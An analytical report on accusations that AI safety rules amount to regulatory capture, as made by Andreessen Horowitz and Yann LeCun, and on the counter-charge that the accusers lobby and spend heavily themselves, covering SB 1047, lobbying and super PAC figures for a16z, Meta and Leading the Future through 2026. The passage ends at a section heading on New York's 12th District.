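# The charge that critics of AI "regulatory capture" are themselves heavy AI lobbyists

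## Regulatory capture and the charge against those who allege it

Since 2023, some investors and technology executives have argued that the push for AI safety rules is a way for leading AI companies to shut out competitors. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), said that lobbying for these rules aims to protect big companies from startups and from open-source software, which anyone may download and modify (Fortune, 2023). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Opponents of a16z and Meta reply that the accusers spend heavily to shape AI policy themselves. This report calls the first claim the capture accusation and the reply the counter-charge.

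Economists and political scientists used the term "regulatory capture" long before AI companies took it up. It means a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that no company asked for is therefore not capture, and neither is a good law that a company lobbied for. Industry influence can make rules too strict or too lax, but the capture accusation concerns only rules that are too strict.

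### Strict rules as a barrier to rivals

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why an industry might want regulation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". Readers have come to treat the paper as the founding text on "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase never appears in it.

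An industry with political power could ask the state for money, but it mostly asks for rules. Stigler's explanation was that a subsidy attracts new firms, which would take a share of it, while control over entry lets existing firms keep the gain. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

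Entry-barrier capture occurs when established firms obtain strict rules that keep competitors out. A rule can do this without requiring a license, because some compliance costs are about the same for firms of any size. Suppose a hypothetical safety law costs every AI developer $1 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal advice. That is 10% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 million, but only 0.01% for a firm with revenue of $10 billion. The large firm would barely notice the cost, and might consider it worth paying if it reduced competition.

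A size threshold changes the result. If the same law covers only developers with revenue above $500 million, the $10 million firm pays nothing, the $10 billion firm still pays 0.01%, and a firm that has just crossed the line pays 0.2%, which is hard to call a barrier to entry. Such a threshold probably would not have surprised Stigler, who thought politics tends to favour the smaller firms within a regulated industry. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries got a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8%.

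But a threshold based on computing power or training cost, rather than revenue, can catch a young company that has raised a lot of money and earned very little. A law that binds only large developers may also hurt small ones if it leads a large developer to stop releasing open models that the small ones use. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, discussed where to set thresholds in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a podcast episode about shielding startups from capture by large incumbents.

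### Weak rules as capture

Many firms that face regulation want less of it. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) used the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which organised firms make regulation less robust than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind federal thrifts and national banks. Moss and Carpenter judged in the book's concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, that industry pressure to reduce regulation was probably by then considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

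Carpenter and Moss also thought that people allege capture far too easily, and they set a high bar for proof. The accuser should say what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could refute, and then show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a firm benefited is not enough, since almost any rule benefits somebody. Showing motive is not enough either, and they quote a P. D. James character's remark that every death is suspicious "if one looked only at motive". They found the evidence incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US case they consider closest to proven.

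In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach objected to the wider definition because the older theorists would not have recognised a failure to regulate as capture. He thought the book's editors wanted to use the word to argue for more regulation, as an earlier generation had used it to argue for deregulation. In his view, the word appeals to both camps because it lets people present an accusation of bad faith as a scientific finding without having to show that a policy is bad. That complaint fits both sides of the AI dispute rather well. Wallach did think the old model was still useful. His example was the tobacco company Philip Morris, which lobbied in the 2000s for federal regulation of tobacco, plausibly because the rules would make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

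### Experts' fears and losers' complaints

The most direct evidence on capture in AI policy comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. Their definition of capture has the same two parts: a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, and industry influence that brings it about through particular mechanisms. The outcomes they list include both rules too weak to protect the public and high barriers to entry, as well as poor federal policies that preempt state ones.

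Most of the interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies' use of AI policy to affect competition, and at least two played it down. One said that developers were not yet seeking regulatory moats because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. The other said that barriers to entry are irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The arithmetic supports this for the largest models (the hypothetical $1 million is 0.1% of a billion-dollar run), but the argument doesn't apply to a small developer covered by a badly drafted law. The point about commercialisation is weaker still now that the leading developers sell their products on a large scale. A former congressional staffer took the possibility of a barrier more seriously, saying that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they need invest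 nothing more while competitors have to catch up.

Seventeen interviews from early 2024 cannot establish what companies want today, and a sample without company employees may lean towards people who worry about lax rules. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was in a state of capture, and Wei and colleagues warned against concluding that it was, because such accusations can be premature while the debate continues.

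In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) tested whether interest groups are more likely to allege regulatory capture when they lose. Yackee asked groups that had taken part in making 41 US Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents whether the process was captured. Although all the groups received the same definition of capture, those involved in the same rulemaking gave different answers, and groups that had failed to achieve their policy goals were more likely to say the process was captured. Yackee suggests that groups may use the label strategically to discredit rules they dislike.

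The result is also consistent with real capture. If industry had captured a rulemaking, the groups on the other side would lose and be right to allege capture. The correlation is therefore a reason for caution about anyone who alleges capture after a defeat, but it doesn't show whether a given allegation is true. The same caution applies to both sides of the AI dispute, since one would expect companies to allege capture when safety rules look likely to pass, and safety advocates to allege it when the rules fail.

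### Where the counter-charge came from

No single person seems to have started the counter-charge, but a hint of it appeared almost as soon as the accusation did. In July 2023, Fortune reported Andreessen's complaint about big companies, then reminded readers that he had been an early investor in Facebook and a member of its board.

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* made a fuller version of the argument in 2024. The writer, a self-described member of the AI safety community, conceded that safety groups were spending more on advocacy than before, but argued that this "pales in comparison to that of the tech giants". The writer counted thirty lobbyists working on Meta's AI agenda and said Andreessen was spending millions on ideas that suited his firm's AI investments. The essay makes only half of the counter-charge, because it compares spending but never mentions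 regulatory capture. It also makes accusers and accused harder to tell apart. The writer describes OpenAI, whose chief executive LeCun had accused of seeking capture, as calling for regulation in public while lobbying to water down the EU's AI Act. If so, one company can seek strict rules in one place and weak ones in another, and both charges could be true of it.

At about that time, the usual retort to the capture accusation may have been about bioterrorism. A commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the Politico report *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* wrote that the open-source camp accused the closed-source companies of seeking capture, while the companies accused the open-source camp of enabling bioterrorism. Lobbying money was not part of the exchange the commenter described.

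Wei and colleagues, also writing in 2024, came closer to the full charge. They called the sincerity of some talk about capture "questionable", particularly when companies make accusations that seem to serve their own interests. Their examples included statements by Andreessen, a16z and LeCun. They made the point in passing and did not investigate it.

By October 2025 the argument had reached the general technology press. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* replied that this "should ring entirely hollow", since Sacks seemed to benefit from capture himself. The article criticized Sacks personally, not a16z or Meta. It cited federal contracts for companies linked to his associate Peter Thiel, and a $22 million funding round from Sacks's firm, Craft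 Ventures, for a startup that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Sacks and Craft say they have sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings. All this bears on conflict of interest, but it does not identify a rule that industry shaped in its favor.

### What the counter-charge might mean

People who make the counter-charge conflate at least three claims that need to be tested separately: that the accusers are inconsistent, that their motives are suspect, and that they are themselves pursuing capture by weakening regulation.

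The charge of inconsistency does the accusers the least damage, because someone who lobbies heavily can still be right about others who do the same. Some accusers aren't even inconsistent. Andreessen objected to the entry barriers that big companies were lobbying for, so he can lobby against those barriers without contradicting himself. LeCun is more exposed, because his complaint, as Tech Newsday reported it, was partly about "massive corporate lobbying", and he made it while working for a company that lobbies heavily.

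Suspect motives are a reason to check a claim, and Yackee's result suggests that checking is worthwhile. But a16z stands to gain if its startups avoid compliance costs, so it would have reason to allege capture whether or not a given bill would entrench large companies. One can find out by reading the bill and working out whom it covers and what it would cost them. The same caution applies to claims by Anthropic, or by any other company that might gain from the rules it supports.

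The claim about capture by weakening is much more serious, but also much harder to establish, because lobbying alone does not amount to capture. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) describes the a16z partner's "winning crusade" against the California AI safety bill that failed in 2024. Intent and action are therefore on the public record, and a16z got the outcome it wanted. Someone who calls this capture still has to show that the campaign contributed appreciably to the governor's veto, since the bill had many other opponents, and that the bill would have served the public, which is what the two sides dispute.

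Carpenter and Moss thought that deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because it has voters' approval. Most of the US fight over AI rules has taken place in legislatures and election campaigns, so much of it may not count as capture under their definition. That argument is weaker to the extent that company money shapes who gets elected.

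The capture accusation has to pass the same test. To prove that safety advocates or AI companies have achieved entry-barrier capture, an accuser would need to point to a strict rule that companies obtained, that keeps competitors out, and that leaves the public worse off. Both charges are easier to support as claims of attempted capture. Even then, an accuser who cites spending must also show what the spender asked for and argue that getting it would hurt the public.

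### How the money is counted

Disclosure law treats lobbying, election spending and nonprofit advocacy differently, and the figures for each measure different things. Lobbying here means paid contact with lawmakers and officials to influence policy. Quarterly federal lobbying reports give one total and list the issues the lobbyists worked on, but they do not divide the total by issue. If a company lobbies on AI, privacy and taxes, outsiders cannot tell how much of the total went to AI.

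According to *Marc Andreessen*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group critical of him, a16z paid Mehlman Consulting $620,000 in 2023–2025 to lobby on AI and digital assets, and paid Cornerstone Government Affairs $420,000 for work on technology, cryptocurrency and energy. Because these payments also covered subjects other than AI, their total overstates the firm's spending on AI lobbying by an unknown amount. Headcounts have a similar defect, because a lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. This applies to Transformer's count of Meta's lobbyists and to a figure cited by Wei and colleagues, that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI-related issues in 2023.

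Election money is easier to trace. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It reports its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. If a super PAC exists only to influence AI policy, its whole budget counts as AI money, unlike a company's lobbying total. Pledges still need to be distinguished from contributions, and money raised from money spent. The listed donor may also be an organisation that does not disclose its own donors.

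That organisation is often a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may campaign on policy and, within limits, on elections, usually without naming its donors. Its annual tax return gives totals, but often a year or more after the spending. A comparison that relies on super PAC filings will therefore understate spending most for the side that puts more of its money through 501(c)(4) groups.

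Corporate grants to other nonprofits are even harder to trace. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025) studied these grants, which are legal and tax-exempt, alongside comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a firm gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the firm. Lobbying reports would not include this money. A company's published lobbying total can therefore overstate its AI lobbying while understating what it spends on influence.

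## Andreessen Horowitz and Meta: their accusations and their lobbying

Marc Andreessen set out the capture accusation in June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay on a16z's website. Much of the essay attacked fears about AI in general, which he called an "irrational" moral panic (Gordon, 2023, *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*). For his argument about capture, he borrowed a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who pointed out in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited both the Baptists who preached against drink and the bootleggers who sold it illegally.

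In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him describing the bootleggers as "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected". Andreessen expected the bootleggers to get their way. He wanted the government to let large AI companies build as fast as they liked, but not to let them achieve regulatory capture.

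The model explains how a self-serving law can attract respectable supporters, but it can't show that a particular law is bad. Alcohol did real harm, regardless of who made money from Prohibition.

Andreessen was blunter on a podcast the next month, saying, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). He described a market that nobody could enter without hiring many lawyers and completing a long list of compliance tasks. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He said that banks' lawyers and lobbyists helped write it and that the biggest banks stayed the biggest. This is weak evidence that the law protected them, because they were already the biggest before it passed.

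An a16z spokesperson declined to tell Confino which big companies Andreessen meant. Andreessen was on the board of one, Meta. But Meta was giving away its models at the time and had as much reason as any startup to fear limits on open-source AI.

### Why the accusation had force

OpenAI was the obvious target of the accusation. On May 16, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. OpenAI then had the best-known AI product in the world, and Stigler's theory predicts almost exactly this kind of request, in which the leading firm in a new industry asks the state to control entry. Altman did say that he didn't want to slow down smaller startups or open-source projects, but he added, "We still need them to comply with things."

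Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, made the same point in September at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Mollman reported that he quoted Stigler and described what happened to Tropos Networks, a Benchmark investment that made equipment for free city-wide wi-fi. Verizon and Comcast lobbied for bills in Pennsylvania that protected them from Tropos, and similar rules spread to other states. Gurley said the leading AI companies were disparaging open-source models in their meetings with the government because they saw those models as their biggest threat.

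Gurley's wi-fi story is better evidence than Andreessen's example of the banks, because Gurley names the companies, the legislature and the competitor that lost. On AI, he had only Altman's request and a guess about the motive behind it. Mollman also noted that venture capitalists stand to benefit if the startups they back can challenge the leading companies. Gurley wanted far more disclosure of political money, and said everyone should know "the minute a check lands".

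Congress never created the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023, and when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". His proposal had been the strongest example of a company asking for an entry barrier. Neither its failure nor his reversal shows that the accusation was wrong in 2023, when the company was asking for that barrier.

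### LeCun's version and Meta's

Yann LeCun made his accusation on X in October 2023, in an exchange with Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. LeCun argued that scientists who warned of catastrophe were giving arguments to companies that wanted open AI research banned. A ban, he said, would leave a small number of companies in control of AI. This cast Tegmark as what Yandle called a Baptist, a sincere campaigner whose cause also serves commercial interests. LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that state-backed Chinese hackers had used its model in a cyberattack. He told a senator who had called for regulation, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

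Meta as a company seems never to have publicly accused its competitors of seeking a cartel. Its objections to AI bills have mostly concerned innovation, open-source release and conflicting state laws. LeCun, a prominent scientist at Meta who has since left, made the accusation often and loudly, but he spoke for himself while the company did the political spending. The counter-charge therefore fits a16z better, because the people who made the accusation there also control the firm's political money.

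### California's SB 1047

The best test of the accusation is SB 1047, a California bill that nearly became law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down models under their control, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

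Opponents of the bill, with a16z among the loudest, said it would entrench the large AI companies. But its $100 million threshold for training costs excluded nearly every startup. If compliance had cost $1 million a year (the hypothetical figure used earlier for a safety law), that would have been at most 1% of the cost of training a covered model.

In July 2024 Wiener wrote an open letter to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator, disputing what they had told founders about the bill. One claim was that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how somebody might misuse a model. Wiener replied that developers could face criminal penalties only for lying to the government, and the legislature later removed those penalties. He also said the shutdown requirement would not end open-source AI, because it did not apply to copies that a developer no longer controlled.

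The opponents had a better argument about liability. Someone who adapted an open model became responsible for it only after spending more than $10 million on the work. Below that, responsibility stayed with the original developer, who can't control what strangers do with a published model. That gave a company in Meta's position a reason to stop publishing the models that startups build on. Losing those models would have hurt startups, but it would not have been entry-barrier capture unless a large company had sought the rule.

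Most of the large companies opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress. Anthropic asked for changes in July, got many of them, and wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competed with OpenAI, said California should probably pass the bill.

OpenAI and Google would probably have supported SB 1047 if they had thought it would protect them from competitors. Their opposition is good evidence that they didn't think so, and it greatly weakens the claim that Big Tech was behind the bill. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic and xAI, which were trying to catch up with OpenAI and might have benefited from a law that slowed every large developer. It also doesn't show that OpenAI would have refused a different barrier, such as the federal license Altman had asked for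 a year earlier, or that the bill was good, since companies oppose bad bills too.

On the most important AI bill of 2024, Andreessen Horowitz was on the same side as Google and Meta, although it says it speaks for startups against large technology companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is close to the reverse of the capture accusation, because he was complaining that the bill let small developers off. Newsom may have had other reasons he didn't state, but anyone who credits or blames a16z for the veto has to explain why he didn't adopt its main argument.

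### What a16z and Meta spent

The table separates lobbying from election money. The lobbying figures come from the two firms' federal disclosures, except Meta's figure for the third quarter of 2026, which comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The New York Times added up the political giving of a16z and its founders in May 2026, and Common Dreams also reported that total. The super PAC figures also come from the Times, as summarized in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026).

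| Who paid | For what | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Federal lobbying | 2023 | $950,000 |
| a16z | Federal lobbying | 2024 | $1.8 million |
| a16z | Federal lobbying | First half of 2025 | $1.49 million |
| a16z and its founders | Federal political giving, excluding Fairshake | 2026 election cycle, to May 2026 | $68 million |
| a16z | Fairshake, a super PAC network for cryptocurrency | November 2024 to May 2026 | $47.5 million |
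| a16z and its founders | All federal political giving | 2026 election cycle, to May 2026 | $115.5 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying | 2025 | About $26 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |
| Meta | Its own super PACs, before refunds | 2025–2026 | $65 million |
| Meta | Its own super PACs, after refunds | To October 2026 | $40 million |

The $115.5 million usually cited for a16z overstates its AI spending, because about two-fifths of it went to Fairshake. The remaining $68 million is an upper limit on the firm's AI spending. The part most clearly meant for AI went to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that a16z helped found. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, each gave that network $25 million by the end of the campaign, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

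The crypto money is still relevant because Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future shared a strategist with Fairshake and hoped to repeat its success. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary.

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). But Meta also has social networks to defend. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) discussed the industry's first-quarter lobbying spending in the context of companies' defeats in court. The comparison shows that Meta has far more lobbying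 capacity than the AI developers, but not that it used more of that capacity on AI.

Meta's super PACs, by contrast, exist to influence AI policy, and they were a new kind of political spending for the company. Its ordinary political action committee gave $663,200 to current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. That is about 1% of the $65 million Meta put into the super PACs. The Times, as Political Wire (2026) quoted it, called the $65 million Meta's biggest election investment and said the company wanted to defeat state legislation that might inhibit AI development.

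Much of that money went back to Meta. The American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC, returned $22 million of Meta's $45 million in July and August 2026. Meta's California group returned $3 million of its $20 million. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Unless Meta gave more after that, its super PACs can have spent at most $40 million of its money on the 2026 elections. Critics who still cite $65 million are citing the amount Meta committed.

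The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed group spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, where Meta has data centers. The California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

According to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026), Meta and Google were also the main funders of California Leads, a committee that spent $17 million on moderate Democrats for the state legislature. The $17 million can't simply be added to Meta's $40 million, because Google paid part of it and Meta's share may have come through Meta's own California group.

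Wolffe describes the Assembly race of Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, whose own polls showed her ahead of her closest Democratic competitor. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. She lost in the primary and blamed the money. Almost all the candidates favored by the new tech-backed groups won, but KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reported that analysts think the groups won mostly by boosting Democrats in safe districts. It is fairly clear that Meta intends to weaken or block state rules, but the new legislators have not yet voted on an AI bill, and we don't know whether the election money will change any rule.

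### Their replies

Meta mainly defends its lobbying by pointing to conflicting state laws. Quartz reported that when the company announced its super PAC, Brian Rice, a vice president of public policy, said a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened investment in AI. Fifty different sets of rules would be a nuisance, but Meta can afford to comply with them better than almost any other company. By the logic of the capture accusation, it should therefore object least.

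*Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that the technology industry also says it is advocating for itself like any other interest group. That is a fair answer to people who think lobbying is improper in itself, but it would apply equally well to OpenAI's lobbying in 2023.

a16z has a more ambitious defense. It says large companies already have plenty of lobbyists in Washington, while startups, which it calls Little Tech, have few people to speak for them and suffer most from rules that need a legal department. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, adds a national argument, that bad policy risks "ceding the future of AI" and with it American economic strength and security.

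a16z presents itself as the smaller party, which the figures support for lobbying but not for elections. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, about 13 times as much as a16z. But even without the crypto money, a16z and its founders had given $68 million toward elections by May 2026, more than Meta committed to its super PACs at their peak.

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy and a former Facebook policy director, presents the firm's position that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and mostly leave its development alone. On this view, someone who commits fraud with a model should be held liable under fraud law, and a small developer should not have to produce safety paperwork because of what others might do with its model. The firm also wants Congress, rather than the states, to set the rules for model development.

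This position is coherent and seems reasonable for ordinary crimes. It works less well for the disasters that SB 1047 was about, where punishing the user afterwards would repair very little and the developer may be the only party able to prevent the harm. The policy may benefit Little Tech, but it would also benefit OpenAI, Google and Meta, because large developers do most of the work that rules on development target.

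a16z also owns shares in some of those large developers. It bought OpenAI shares by early 2023 and invested in xAI in 2024. It led a large funding round for the French developer Mistral in 2023 and a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab is a startup, but with $2 billion it can pay for a compliance department. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Leads AI Venture Ranking* reported that the firm came first in a 2026 academic ranking of investors in US AI companies. The ranking's points come from a model and do not measure money invested.

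SB 1047 would have applied to the biggest AI developers in a16z's portfolio and few of the small ones, so the Little Tech defense looks incomplete. But the firm's holdings don't explain everything it says. When Andreessen attacked chief executives who wanted a cartel, a16z owned shares in OpenAI, whose chief executive had just asked the Senate for AI licensing. A successful cartel would have made those shares more valuable. Andreessen may have expected to gain more from the rest of the portfolio, or he may have believed what he said.

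### A former partner's objection

John O'Farrell, the first general partner whom Andreessen and Horowitz hired, left a16z in May 2025. The next year, in the New York Times essay *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026), he wrote that the firm and its allies were repeating what had worked for cryptocurrency. Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million by then. In his view, it wanted to "intimidate politicians" who engaged too aggressively with AI rules, rather than argue for a policy.

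O'Farrell still has money in a16z's funds, with significant positions in AI and cryptocurrency. The campaign he criticized might therefore make him richer, which is a reason to take him seriously. He also disclosed that he might give money to efforts to expose the AI lobby. His claim about intimidation is an inference from the network's choice of targets and from advertisements that barely mentioned AI. He does not describe any private discussions at the firm.

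O'Farrell doesn't side with the people who make the counter-charge, either. Public First Action, the pro-regulation group backed by Anthropic executives, was spending against Leading the Future, and he wrote that he understood the impulse but did not support it. "Huge political spending is toxic to our democracy", he argued, whichever side pays. He would rather the industry spent the money on teaching politicians and the public about AI, on better public services, and on research into problems such as job losses. He accepts a16z's premise that bad regulation could cripple a useful technology, but he objects to using a super PAC to prevent it, or to oppose another super PAC.

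## Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the network that O'Farrell criticized, launched in August 2025 to support candidates of both parties who favor light AI regulation and to oppose those who don't. Its parent super PAC raises most of the network's publicly reported money. The network has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit called Build American AI, which runs policy ads and doesn't have to name its donors. Two political consultants run the network: Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the Republican firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer.

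Four people gave nearly all of the $50.3 million that the super PAC received in 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million between them in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). The firm of Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission, and the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big.

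The network also lists the AI search company Perplexity among its main donors, but NOTUS gives no amount. All but about $300,000 of the parent's 2025 receipts came from its four largest donors, so Perplexity can't have given the parent much that year. The company may have given to a nonprofit instead, or promised money for later.

In 2023 OpenAI was the main target of the capture accusation, because Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Two years later its president was funding the same campaign as the founders of a16z. OpenAI itself is not on the donor list, but its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, took part in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policies, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. OpenAI's leaders may have changed their minds about strict rules, or they may only ever have wanted rules that suited OpenAI. Either way,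 a network with these donors is hard to describe as Little Tech's defense against the large AI companies.

### The Fairshake model

The network took its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Fairshake gives modest help to many friendly candidates who will probably win anyway, and spends large sums against a few opponents. Transformer reported that a person familiar with the approach told the New Yorker, "if you are anti we will tear you apart". According to Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in 2024, in addition to the $10 million against Katie Porter.

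The attacks need not mention the industry. The ads against Porter accused her of mistreating her staff because, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explained, hardly any voters cared about her views on cryptocurrency. The ads were really aimed at other politicians. If the threat works, legislators drop bills before anyone spends money against them, and election results won't show it. A high win rate may also mean very little. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at 39 candidates whom a crypto advocacy group endorsed in 2024 and found that 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90% chance of winning.

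Leading the Future's ads followed the same pattern. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA". That campaign was one of more than 300 online ad campaigns that Koltai (2026) analyzed in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

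The two messages contradict each other, but they make sense if the aim is to have allies in both parties rather than to persuade anyone about AI. They also weaken the argument that deregulation by elected bodies isn't capture because voters approved it, since someone who voted for Gober as a "MAGA warrior" has not approved anything about AI.

Piper doubted that the model would work for AI. Most voters ignore cryptocurrency, so the crypto industry can attack a candidate without turning them against it, but voters increasingly care about AI and may resent that industry's spending. Even for crypto, the model looks weaker than it did. In November 2026 Brown won a Senate race in Ohio despite more than $64 million, by White's count, in crypto spending against him and for his opponent.

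### Pledges, receipts and spending

The network announced more than $100 million in funding at its launch. In January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, counting its nonprofits, and still had $70 million. But the parent super PAC reported receiving only $50.3 million, and gifts from Conway and Lonsdale's firm to the two party arms bring the disclosed total to about $51 million. The remaining $74 million or so does not appear in super PAC filings.

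Some of the missing money probably went to nonprofits. But if the network really had received $125 million and had $70 million left, it had spent $55 million in under five months. Its three super PACs can't have spent much of that, because they still held almost $50 million at the end of the year. Build American AI's advertising campaign for preemption cost $10 million, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, which leaves much of the $55 million unexplained. Part of the $125 million was probably pledges.

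The next quarter's figures suggest the same. The parent super PAC raised $25 million in the first three months of 2026, but the network's own total rose only from $125 million to "more than $140 million", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The simplest explanation is that the January total already included some of that $25 million as a pledge, although "more than" leaves room for others.

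The table lists the main figures by what they measure. The June figures are OpenSecrets' tally of federal filings, as reported in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and the final balance comes from WIRED, as relayed by Stan.

| What the figure measures | When | Amount |
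|---|---|---|
| Funding announced at launch | August 2025 | More than $100 million |
| Network's own fundraising total, with nonprofits | Second half of 2025 | $125 million |
| Parent super PAC's reported receipts | Second half of 2025 | $50.3 million |
| Network's own running total, with nonprofits | April 2026 | More than $140 million |
| Money raised, from federal filings | June 2026 | More than $75 million |
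| Money spent on races, from federal filings | June 2026 | $23.5 million |
| Transfers from the parent to Think Big and American Mission | Second quarter of 2026 | $20 million |
| Parent's cash after those transfers | End of June 2026 | $31.5 million |
| Network's cash after the election | November 2026 | Just over $20 million |

Adding the $20 million in transfers to the receipts would count the same money twice. The filings are the safest basis for comparing the network with other spenders. The $125 million figure may be closer to the network's true size, but outsiders cannot check it.

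### New York's 12th District

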